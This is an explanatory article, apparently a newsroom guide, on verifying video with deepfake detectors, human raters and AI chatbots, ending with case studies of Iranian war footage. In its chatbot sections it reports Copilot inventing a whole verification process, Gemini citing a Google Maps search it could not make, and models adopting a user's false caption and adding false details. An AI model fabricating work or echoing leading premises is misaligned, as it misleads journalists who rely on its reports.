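Some detectors score individual frames and average the results. Others, called temporal detectors, also analyse how the picture changes from one frame to the next.

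The penalty doesn't depend on which differences the network uses to separate the two groups. If all the fakes in the collection happened to be sharper than the real videos, the network could reach a low penalty by measuring sharpness, but it would then do badly on a blurry fake.

To make a face swap, a program generates a face and blends it into a real frame, which leaves faint traces around the join. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that detectors use these traces as a shortcut. A detector that does so will find little evidence in a fully generated frame, because there is no join. It may also flag ordinary edits that combine pictures without AI.

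Platforms compress videos by discarding fine detail, including much of the faint pattern a detector relies on, and the compression adds patterns of its own. A detector trained on clean files can therefore miss a fake downloaded from a messaging app, or flag a genuine video because its compression patterns resemble something in the fakes the detector was trained on.

Software that detects AI-generated photographs well may not do well on video. The University of Florida (2026) reports a study in which programs were up to 97% accurate on pictures of faces but no better than chance on videos. People did no better than chance on the pictures but judged about two-thirds of the videos correctly. A newsroom should therefore ask what kind of material a program's advertised accuracy was measured on.

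### What AUROC measures

Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of fakes a detector flags against the share of genuine clips it flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

AUROC = P(a random fake scores higher than a random genuine clip)

Suppose a detector scores two fakes at 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine clips at 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a fake with a genuine clip, and the fake scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 75%. A perfect detector gets 100% and a coin toss gets 50%. Below 50%, the detector tends to score genuine clips higher than fakes.

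AUROC measures how well a detector ranks fake clips above real ones. How often its flags are right also depends on the threshold and on the share of incoming clips that are fake.

### Testing detectors on 2026 generators

The DF26 benchmark (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to recent fakes. To build it, the researchers collected 271 real clips of one person speaking straight to the camera, in a studio interview or in an official statement. An AI model described each clip from four of its frames. The researchers gave these descriptions to seven video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine 1.0, and gave some of them the first frame of the real clip as a starting picture too. This produced 2,420 synthetic clips.

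All the clips are five seconds long, silent and at the same resolution. The researchers rejected source videos with on-screen text, so that a detector couldn't tell real from fake by a caption or a channel's logo.

They then tested nine published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors had done well on a newer collection of face fakes, with AUROCs between 75.6% and 94.3%. On DF26, the best of them, GenD-PE, scored 69.7%, and the detector that had scored 94.3% on the face fakes fell to 49.8%, about the level of chance.

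The averages hide large differences between generators. A temporal detector called PwTF-DVD scored 92.9% on clips that Alibaba's Wan 2.2 made from text, but 26.7% on clips from Veo 3.1. This means that in 73% of the pairs with Veo, it rated the genuine clip as more suspicious. A user could reverse its verdicts for Veo, but only if they already knew that the clip came from Veo. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found a similar spread with other tools. The AUROC of one detector, RECCE, ranged from 45% to 86% across seven generators.

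To see how much of the failure came from the old training data, Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on official-statement clips from a single generator, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on the other two kinds of scene. Its AUROC rose from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% on Veo 3.1, although it had not been trained on clips from either. It did not improve on Kling 3.0. Training on a different generator, LTX 2.3, lowered the average AUROC across all generators from 76.0% to 72.3%.

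So newer training data can help a great deal, but the developers had no obvious way to predict which generator's clips would help. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection Technology in 2025* (2025) reports that some scholars think the makers of detectors are steadily falling behind the companies that make generators. The retraining result suggests that a detector can partly catch up if its maker updates it often. A newsroom choosing a tool should ask when its maker last retrained it and on what data.

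### How people did on the same clips

Shykula and colleagues also tested people, mostly volunteer students from technical universities. An estimated 118 participants completed 232 sessions of 30 clips, ten from DF26 and the rest from two older collections. They could replay each clip up to ten times. They recognised 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the older collections. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real DF26 clips.

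The participants weren't guessing at random. They called 52.6% of the fake clips fake, a rate the researchers describe as barely above chance, but they called only 24.0% of the real clips fake. A fake clip was therefore about 2.2 times as likely as a real one to be called fake. These verdicts are informative, but far too weak to decide whether to broadcast a clip.

Even that small advantage disappeared when one generator, LTX 2.3, started from a frame of the real clip. Participants called only 25.2% of the results fake, almost the same rate as for genuine footage. Three of the detectors still had AUROCs of about 80% or more on those clips, evidently because they used traces that people couldn't see.

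The experiment was harder than newsroom work in some ways, because a verifier can listen to the sound, look up the speaker and phone someone. It was easier in others, because half of the clips were fake, which is rarely true of a newsroom's incoming video, and the participants had nothing else to do. *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, by Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, found that people detected fewer deepfakes when fakes were rare, when clips were brief or low-quality, and when viewers had to divide their attention. A verifier on a busy night may face all four conditions at once.

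### When most clips are genuine

Rare fakes also cause trouble for software, because a flag only multiplies the odds that a clip was fake to begin with. As an illustration, suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, of which 50 are synthetic. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real clips:

fakes flagged = 50 × 0.90 = 45

real clips flagged = 950 × 0.10 = 95

share of flags that are right = 45 ÷ (45 + 95) = 32%

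The detector flags 140 clips, and about two-thirds of them are real. If the newsroom rejected every flagged clip, it would throw away 95 genuine videos to keep out 45 fakes. The other 860 clips include only five fakes, so an unflagged clip is 99.4% likely to be real, only slightly more than the 95% for a clip picked at random.

The next table varies the assumptions. The second row uses a share of fakes close to the share of AI-made falsehoods among Full Fact's checks. The last row uses GenD-PE's result on DF26 at the threshold where its false-positive and false-negative rates are both 35.9%.

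| Assumptions, for 1,000 clips | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fakes; catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 250 fakes; same detector | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| 50 fakes; stricter threshold that catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 30 | About 10 | 76% |
| 50 fakes; GenD-PE's error rates on DF26 | 32 | 341 | 9% |

A stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct, but in this example the software misses 20 fakes instead of five. A newsroom might accept many false alarms if it uses flags only to decide which clips to examine first, but it would need very few if it planned to call a politician's video fake on air.

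A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. In the original example, a second detector with the same error rate as the first, but independent errors, would also flag about 40 of the 45 fakes but only nine or ten of the 95 real clips, so a clip flagged by both would be fake 81% of the time. But if both detectors had learned the same shortcut from the same training videos, they might flag the same clips, and the second would add no information.

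*The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* gives an example of useful disagreement between detectors. The researchers found that two detectors relied on different cues. Separately, the detectors had AUROCs of 91.3% and 90%, and averaging their scores raised the AUROC to 94%.

### Combining people and detectors

People and software may differ even more than two detectors do. In early 2025 a US judge asked researchers at Northwestern University to make a deepfake from a video of him chopping wood. They replaced his face with those of two consenting people, and detectors failed to classify the results correctly. The researchers suspected that this was because the camera moved and the face was small and partly hidden as the judge swung the axe.

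That failure led Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) to compare 200 people with 95 detectors in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. They used two sets of up to 1,000 videos, half of them fake. One set, DF40, came from YouTube and mostly showed well-lit faces looking at the camera. For the other, CharadesDF, volunteers used their own devices to film themselves at home doing things such as drinking coffee or opening a closet. The researchers then made face swaps from the recordings.

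Each participant rated 60 videos from one set on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings, giving more weight to people who had done better on other videos, and did the same for the detectors. The combined score was halfway between the two averages.

| Accuracy | YouTube videos | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People, pooled | 89.0% | 92.8% |
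| Detectors, pooled | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors, pooled | 94.1% | 92.4% |

On the YouTube videos, the combination beat both groups. On the home videos, which look more like eyewitness footage, it did no better than people's pooled judgments alone. Most of the improvement there came from asking several people instead of one. A newsroom could do the same without buying software, by having colleagues rate a clip separately before discussing it.

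People and detectors tended to make opposite mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues counted the cases in which a pooled score was off by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. People made 27 such errors across both sets, and 22 of them were fakes they had taken for real. The detectors made eight, all of them real videos flagged as fake, possibly because compression leaves similar traces in real and fake videos.

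No video badly fooled both the people and the detectors, and the combined score had no bad misses. Postiglione and colleagues present this as evidence that people and detectors complement each other. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each group had so few bad misses that they probably wouldn't have overlapped even if they were unrelated. Averaging also pulls extreme scores towards the middle. If people score a fake at 0.1 and the detectors score it at 0.5, the combined score is 0.3, which is still wrong but no longer counts as a bad miss. The higher accuracy on the YouTube videos is better evidence that combining the scores helped.

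The study also compared how reliable people's and detectors' confidence was. On the YouTube videos, people's confidence averaged 87% when they were right and 74% when they were wrong. The detectors' averages were 85% and 81%, so a detector's confidence was a weak indicator of whether it was correct. People's beliefs about their own skill before the task did not predict how well they did.

People's confidence also doesn't always match their accuracy. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly judged 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes but felt equally confident about both.

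The fakes in CharadesDF were face swaps, and raters could sometimes see that a face didn't fit its body. Fully generated clips don't combine one person's face with another's body, and the much lower human score on DF26 suggests that pooled human judgments might be less accurate on them. Testing this would require repeating the comparison with 2026 generators.

### How journalists used a detector

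These experiments asked people only whether a clip was fake. *Dungeons & Deepfakes*, published in 2024, studied what journalists do when they also have sources to call and a deadline to meet. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Mississippi ran role-playing exercises with 24 US journalists. As in Dungeons & Dragons, the journalist chose an action and the person running the session described the consequences. One available action was to run a video through DeFake, a detector the researchers were building for newsrooms.

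In South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*, the reporter Scott Morgan describes a session from an early trial during the 2020 US election campaign. He played the editor of a large news agency who sees a post from Elon Musk's verified account saying that Musk is stepping down as head of Tesla. Morgan tried Tesla's front office and reached nobody who could help. A contact at the company knew nothing. The supposed successor's account had posted only once. Three buttons on the screen let Morgan publish the story as real, publish it as fake, or publish nothing.

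Meanwhile the post drew 3,000 views in 15 minutes, and Tesla's shares fell 5%. Morgan held back the story but chose to tell readers that the post was unverified. Then a new post from Musk's account said that someone had hacked it. Morgan agreed to report the hack, though he hadn't spoken to anyone who could confirm it. He was right, but called it a good guess. In two later scenarios DeFake rated the videos as probably fake, but he says he relied more on his sense that the circumstances were wrong than on those ratings.

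According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024), the 24 journalists in the full study mostly began with their usual methods, such as contacting established sources, and might turn to the detector when they ran into barriers, including a lack of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large social or political effect. A few relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression.

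That last habit is easy to understand, because agreement feels like confirmation. How much agreement should count depends on the detector. A journalist who thinks a clip has a 50% chance of being fake should raise that estimate to 64% if a detector with GenD-PE's error rates on DF26 flags it. Even 64% is too high if the journalist and the detector are reacting to the same blurry compression.

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies with 15,016 participants. Combining human judgement with a model's prediction improved accuracy, but when the model was wrong, seeing its prediction sometimes made people less accurate.

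By 2025 the *Dungeons & Deepfakes* researchers had also run the exercise with journalists in Bangladesh. Time pressure, the importance of the story and an explicit suspicion that a video was fake affected how they used the tool. The researchers again saw people accept an answer because software had produced it, or because it fitted what they already believed.

The exercises show how journalists behave with a detector, but not how accurate today's detectors are. The original study predates all seven generators in DF26, and the results on those generators make over-reliance a bigger risk than it was in 2024. Many journalists may avoid the problem by not using specialist tools at all. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, found that journalists often prefer familiar tools such as Google, because in-house verification tools take time to learn or don't fit their editorial routines.

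Saniat Javid Sohrawardi, who helped build DeFake and ran Morgan's session, wants developers to tell users when their tools work best and worst, including how poor lighting and heavy compression affect the results. He also says journalists should be able to verify a video from its context without a detector, though it will take longer.

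## Using AI models as assistants in verification

A detector only estimates whether AI made a clip. General AI models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can help with most other steps of verification, because users can give them a picture and ask a question about it in ordinary language. Within seconds, they can suggest where a street is or translate a shop sign, but their wrong answers are as fluent as their correct ones.

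### What newsrooms hand to AI

Journalists use AI partly to notice things they would otherwise miss. Foeke Postma, a researcher at Bellingcat, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* that chatbots help him interpret signs, plants and building styles he might not recognise at once. Most of the chatbots tested for the article could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location.

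AI can also get through more material than a newsroom has time for. Full Fact's software transcribes audio and video and flags possible false claims, according to IJNet's *5 AI-powered fact-checking tools for journalists*. Other newsrooms want AI to translate documents, identify weapons or vehicles, and sort large collections of footage. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the company's Mythos Preview model took about 11 minutes to analyse 37,000 words of simulated social media posts, which a person would need about two and a half hours just to read.

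### AP Verify and the Verification Plugin

The Associated Press (AP) released AP Verify to other newsrooms in December 2025, after its own journalists had used it for about a year. It is a website where journalists can submit a photograph, video or text. Depending on the tool they pick, it returns a suggested location, the objects and landmarks it recognises, a transcript, earlier copies of the picture, or an estimate of whether AI wrote the text. It also includes a chatbot and warns users when a colleague is already checking the same clip.

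Much of the software comes from other companies, according to Brooker's *AP launches verification dashboard for publishers to meet ‘demand for authenticity’*. Graylark supplies geolocation, Trint supplies transcription and GPTZero supplies text detection. GPTZero, which has an interest in the product's success, reports that about a dozen newsrooms have had month-long trials, and that many wanted a standard way to check doubtful content and record their work.

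AP's examples mostly use the older methods. Its journalists used reverse image search and a people finder to reach the person who filmed a flood in Texas, and people-search tools to confirm the source of an eyewitness video of Charlie Kirk's assassination. NewscastStudio's *AP launches AP Verify to support digital content authentication in newsrooms* gives two more examples, a meteor sighting and a mislabelled football video. None of these cases shows how often the AI-suggested locations are right. Aimee Rinehart, who was AP's senior product manager for AI strategy, told Brooker that "none of the tools are 100%" and that AP would never recommend publishing on a tool's result alone.

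The Verification Plugin, a Chrome extension, has more than 140,000 users. EBU's *And that's a wrap!* (2025) describes it as free and open to the public, although its makers designed it for journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders. It can split a video into frames and send them to several reverse image search engines, according to the *InVID* entry in Bellingcat's guide to tools.

Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, describe the part of the plugin that coordinates the checks:

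1. The user pastes a link or uploads a picture or video.
2. If it is a link, the program copies the text, pictures, videos and links from the page.
3. It compares the text and pictures with a database of known fakes, and looks up the website or social media account in lists of unreliable sources and fact-checkers.
4. It shows any matches and warnings, and recommends further tools for each picture or video.

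According to EBU's *veraAI Tutorial 3* (2025), those tools include a Content Credentials reader for pictures and the Geolocalizer, which estimates a picture's location from visual clues. For videos, they include keyframe extraction and a deepfake detector.

A match with a known fake is probably the most useful result, because it comes with a link to the original fact-check. The plugin's scores for writing style are much weaker evidence. One program marks sentences that use any of 23 persuasion techniques, and its average F1 score is 23.7 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of marks that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the program marks:

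F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, both would be about 24%, so roughly three marks in four would be wrong. The average counts rare techniques as heavily as common ones, which lowers the score, but a journalist still shouldn't reject a source because of these marks.

The assistant also failed to copy the page in 31% of requests in 2025. Some users had submitted bad links, and social media platforms often limit access or change their layout. In a survey of 72 people at a fact-checking conference, average satisfaction was 3.56 out of 5.

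### Bellingcat's geolocation tests

Bellingcat first tested chatbots on geolocation in 2023 and found they struggled. In April 2025 its founder, Eliot Higgins, wrote that they had improved dramatically. In the passage quoted by Willison (2025), Higgins compared AI to an electric whisk, which does the same job as a hand whisk but faster, and the cook still has to check the result.

In June 2025 Bellingcat asked 20 models to locate the same 25 photographs from its staff's holidays, for a total of 500 tests. The pictures came from every continent, and some had no signs or landmarks. Using private photographs made it harder for a model to succeed by finding a published copy. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens, and the other models did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best.

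Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports a second trial two months later. Postma left out five photographs that had appeared in the first article and scored each answer from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (a correct and specific place, such as a neighbourhood or trail). For an investigator, though, no attempt may be better than a confident wrong answer.

Google's AI Mode, a search service that uses a version of Gemini, ranked first. OpenAI's new GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high. In one test image, o4-mini-high correctly identified a city street with skyscrapers in the background, while GPT-5 Thinking chose the wrong country. OpenAI had also withdrawn o4-mini-high, so a newsroom that had picked it after the June test could no longer use it.

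One photograph showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. In the first trial, most models recognised the country, but many chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. A person can check in a minute that Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier. A journalist who asked several chatbots and took their agreement as confirmation would have identified the wrong town. Only AI Mode, in the second trial, named Noordwijk.

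### Where AI geolocation stands in 2026

The best models now locate photographs about as well as expert players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people work out where Google Street View pictures were taken. In September 2026 Anthropic published a test on 6,000 Flickr photographs. The models received no location data and could not search the web. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres, and 23.7% of its answers were within 1 kilometre of the right place.

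In an earlier study of competitive play, the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players had a median error of 151 kilometres. Another of Anthropic's models, Opus 5, had a median error of 181 kilometres. The comparison with players is rough, because they saw different pictures and could move around the scene. Anthropic was also testing its own models, though its purpose was to measure how useful they could be for surveillance.

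For verification, the 23.7% matters more than the comparison with players. Newsrooms need to identify the street, and more than three-quarters of the best model's answers missed by over a kilometre. Narrowing the search from the whole world to a circle with a radius of 37 kilometres is a great help, but that circle still covers about 4,300 square kilometres.

Newer models aren't always better. *GeoGuessBench*, a small public benchmark, tested 15 models on up to 100 Street View locations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 93% for the company's older o3. The models' stated confidence also meant different things:

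| Model | Average stated confidence | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 95% |
| o3 | 69% | 93% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 86% | 66% |

Each model had only one try at each location, and the benchmark left out answers its software couldn't read, so small differences mean little. But a reporter who trusted GPT-4o Mini over o3 because it was more confident would usually have made a mistake.

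### Right places with wrong reasons

A journalist can check the clues a model lists in its explanation, but this may not solve the problem. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tested how good those explanations are. Three expert GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, Radu Casapu, wrote down the clues that led them to each location, and AI models did the same, across 500 scenes. Another AI model then used F1 to score how closely each model's explanation matched an expert's.

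| Who explained | Right country | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 90–97% | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 44 |
| Llama 3.2, a small open model | 58% | 24 |
| A model told the location but not shown the picture | Not applicable | 18 |

The experts scored only 57 against one another because they often chose different clues, so 57 is a fairer target than 100. GPT-4.1 gave the best explanations of any model tested but had the lowest accuracy in its group, which means a good explanation is not a reliable sign of a right answer.

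Some of the errors would mislead a journalist. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech road in Germany because of a roadside post that it described as the standard German design. It correctly placed another scene in Ukraine, but its answer cited a Google Maps search that had "confirmed" the exact village, although the model had no access to Google Maps.

James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that the models recognise a place first and look for supporting evidence afterwards. He told Georgia Tech (2026) that this would explain why invented details so often fit the answer. If he is right, journalists can't tell from the listed clues how a model reached its answer. The clues can still be useful, but if a model cites a post, for example, a journalist has to check that the post is in the picture and that the neighbouring country doesn't have the same kind.

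### How chatbots mistake one picture for another

In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots that can search the web. When given a picture, most seemed to describe it in words and then search for those words. One described a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling, photographed after the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, and matched it to a picture of a shelled kitchen in Ukraine. A fingerprint search would be unlikely to confuse the two, because it compares the pictures themselves.

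The centre used ten published press photographs, which a fact-checker could have traced quickly by reverse image search. Of 280 queries, only 14 produced the right place, date and photographer. Grok identified a picture of the 2024 Valencia floods as Venice, Italy, after giving too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach". Columbia Journalism Review describes a report from Microsoft's Copilot that listed metadata checks, reverse image searches and a shadow calculation. Copilot had made up the whole investigation, and identified a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar as a cathedral in Moscow.

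Staff at the human rights organisation WITNESS tested chatbots on AI-generated images and video, which had no real location to identify. They generated a night-time video labelled "CCTV – Gaza Border", and ChatGPT suggested two real border crossings as possible locations. ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted an AI-generated picture of Times Square as genuine and described its landmarks. The staff describe these and several other tests in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*.

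One test used a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that burned down in July 2025. The testers edited a photograph to restore the building and added the timestamp 15 October 2025, 10:45 a.m. Gemini cited the shadows and street activity as support for that time. It mentioned the fire only when the testers asked whether the picture showed the building as it looked now. The shadows may well have fitted 10:45, but a shadow calculation can't show that the building no longer existed by then.

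The wording of a question can change the answer too. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the testers asked neutrally. When they wrote that they had read it was from the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini placed the scene in Los Angeles and added false details. A journalist who pastes a viral caption into the question may therefore get an answer that repeats the caption as if it were a finding.

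These tests show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. WITNESS found that later runs of one test gave more accurate answers. This improvement is encouraging, but it also means that a second investigator may not be able to repeat the first one's result.

### Asking a chatbot whether a video is real

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, measured how often chatbots fail when asked whether a video is real, a common request. For *AI Fools Itself* (2026), Chomnalez and Marchl made 20 videos of false claims with OpenAI's Sora generator, then used a free tool to make a copy of each without the visible watermark. They uploaded the originals and the copies to three chatbots and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Each chatbot gave 40 answers about the originals and 40 about the copies.

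| Chatbot | Failed without watermark | Failed with watermark | Admitted it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

Refusals counted as failures because they didn't tell users that the video was AI-made. But many answers were confidently wrong. ChatGPT and Gemini both treated a fake video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old as real, and claimed that news sources supported this. Grok attributed one of the watermarked videos to "Sora News", which doesn't exist. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated.

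NewsGuard tested no genuine videos, so its results don't measure how often the chatbots would call a real clip fake. Even if ChatGPT never made that mistake, it would be only 1.08 times as likely to leave a genuine video unflagged as one of these fakes (100 ÷ 92.5). For Gemini the ratio would be about 1.3. The actual ratios are probably lower, because every chatbot in the Tow Center's test called at least one genuine press photograph AI-generated, and one chatbot did so for six of the ten photographs.

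A chatbot can also miss a record that dedicated software can read. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes uploading a Sora video that still had its Content Credentials. The official checker displayed them, but ChatGPT answered that the file had none.

In a newer trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims that were already circulating, shortly before publishing its own fact-checks. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT supplied a street name, a date and an Israeli news outlet as the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and repeated the mistake after Full Fact had published its article.

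Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked in total, so the 39 errors it found can't be converted into an error rate. OpenAI and Google objected that it had tested the models through developer APIs instead of the consumer apps. OpenAI added that some questions contained links to posts instead of the pictures themselves, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google said it repeated the test on its website, which consistently debunked the claims. By then, however, Full Fact's articles were online, and several models had already corrected themselves by citing them. A journalist checking a new video can't rely on this, because no one has published a fact-check yet.

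### Treating an answer as a lead

As a working rule, then, an AI answer is a lead, and it counts as evidence only after a person has matched it to a source that others can open. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, similarly told Columbia Journalism Review that a chatbot's reasoning is "just a first draft" that is valuable if it offers a clue to verify.

Suppose a chatbot suggests that a clip shows a particular junction in Isfahan. The journalist opens a satellite image, compares the bend in the road and the buildings around it with the clip, and finds the camera position by hand. The published note cites the satellite image, so readers can repeat the match even if the chatbot gives them a different answer or its maker withdraws the model.

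Verifiers should match the location using details that the model was unlikely to have relied on. A model suggests a place because it resembles the picture, so finding the same roof style and kind of trees there confirms little. Thousands of other streets may share them. The exact spacing of three buildings along a bend is much better evidence.

The same rule applies to other tasks. A translated threat counts as evidence once a speaker of the language has listened to the recording, and a missile identification counts as evidence once someone has compared the fragment with reference photographs. If a chatbot cites a web page, the journalist has to read the page. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions research in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI search summaries lacked support in the pages they cited.

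### The case for using AI more

Some people would find this rule too cautious, since the models have improved quickly. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives to six chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. Caulfield said he now prefers to start with chatbots when looking for sources outside his expertise. He also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better.

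The result is encouraging, but the questions were about written claims, some of which had been circulating for months. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when reliable sources are scarce. Such sources are usually scarce in the first hour after an explosion, when newsrooms most need help with video.

The stronger argument for AI is that a lead can save time even when it is often wrong. Suppose finding a street by hand takes three hours, and a model suggests five candidates that take four minutes each to check. Checking all five costs 20 minutes. If the right street is among them 40% of the time, the average search takes:

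20 + 0.60 × 180 = 128 minutes

That saves 52 minutes on average. The suggestions are worth checking whenever they have more than an 11% chance (20 ÷ 180) of including the right street. This assumes that the journalist rejects the wrong candidates, which is harder close to a deadline. Later experiments on AI assistance test how well people reject wrong suggestions.

Sorting large collections is harder to fit to the rule. If a model picks 500 relevant clips out of 10,000, a team can check those 500, but nobody sees what the model missed among the other 9,500. Suppose the team watches 100 of the rejected clips, chosen at random, and finds nothing relevant. At a 95% confidence level, up to about 3% of the rejected clips, or some 285 videos, could still be relevant. One of them might be the only clip that shows who fired first. A team can reduce that risk by using the model to rank all the clips,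 then watching them in order for as long as it has time.

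## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to publish

After these checks, an investigator may have identified the street, found no earlier copy of the video, received an uncertain detector score and had no reply from the uploader. Somebody then has to weigh these findings and decide whether to publish. In June 2025 several large newsrooms published the same six-second clip and later had to withdraw it.

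### The Evin prison video

On 23 June 2025, near the end of a twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. A black-and-white clip that looked like surveillance footage showed the prison gate blowing up. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted it on X. DW reported on 27 June that The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD had used the clip and then removed it.

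Much of what the clip suggested was true. It showed the correct gate, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025) used satellite images, heat data, witness accounts and early videos to place the strikes between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. and found that they had destroyed the main entrance.

DW exposed the clip by finding an old photograph of the same view of the gate in a Voice of America article from May 2023. The photograph showed the same tiles missing on the left and the same leafless shrubs in the corner. Taouk and Hair (2025), who examined the clip for the Australian broadcaster ABC, report that GetReal, a deepfake detection company, matched the photograph to the clip's first frame. GetReal's co-founder, Hany Farid, thought somebody had probably given the photograph to an AI program that turns pictures into video, but he could not confirm this by forensic analysis because the clip was too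 heavily compressed.

The shrubs are stronger evidence than the tiles. A genuine recording from 2025 would show the same missing tiles if nobody had repaired the wall. But it should also show green shrubs, because shrubs in Tehran have leaves in June and pictures taken at the prison after the strike show green ones. Other oddities also suggested that the video was not genuine, including a door whose straight edges wobbled and, as CBS News reported, an incorrect sign above the entrance.

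Four months later, researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto traced one early copy to a network of more than 50 fake X accounts. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) found that one of these accounts had posted the clip at 12:05 p.m., while the bombing was still going on. The earliest video of the aftermath they found on X that appeared genuine was posted a minute later. They concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely running the network.

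They also took the timing as a sign that the operators had prepared the clip in advance. That is plausible, but the strikes had begun 48 minutes earlier, which may have been long enough to animate an old photograph. A second video, professionally edited and posted within an hour of the last strike, is better evidence of preparation.

### The Borhan Street video

Eight days before the Evin strike, two explosions hit the Tajrish area of northern Tehran. A 12-second video shows one blast in a building and another throwing cars into the air at a junction. Nobody disputes that the attack happened or that it killed civilians, but specialists disagree about the video.

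Alimardani and Gregory (2025) describe the disagreement in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of experts who examine suspicious media for the human rights organisation WITNESS, found evidence of generative AI, while BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery. WITNESS staff add in their Reuters Institute article that the detection experts noticed blurring in parts of the frame, and motorcycles and pedestrians that reacted unnaturally to the blast. Other investigators had matched the buildings and worked out the coordinates of both explosions.

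The two groups' findings don't necessarily conflict, because somebody could have altered part of a genuine recording without moving a single building.

The clip was a recording of a surveillance screen and had no metadata. Filming a screen can cause blurring, so the blurring is weak evidence of AI. The motorcycles' movement would be harder to explain by filming a screen, but few people know how a motorcycle moves when a missile explodes nearby.

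BBC Persian's *What do we see in the new video of the Israeli attack* (2025) confirmed the video by comparing it with pictures taken just after the attack and during repairs. Sinaiee's *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll* (2025) reports that the Iranian fact-checking site Factnameh also judged it genuine. On this evidence, the video is more likely genuine than not, though the comparisons can't rule out a small alteration.

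The strength of the comparisons as evidence depends on when the video appeared. Both articles by WITNESS staff say Iranian state media circulated it on 15 June, the day of the attack. But The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025) reports that state television aired it on 3 July, and Sinaiee gives the same day for its release on social media. By 3 July, pictures of the damage had been online for more than two weeks, so a forger could have copied them.

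### What a location match rules out

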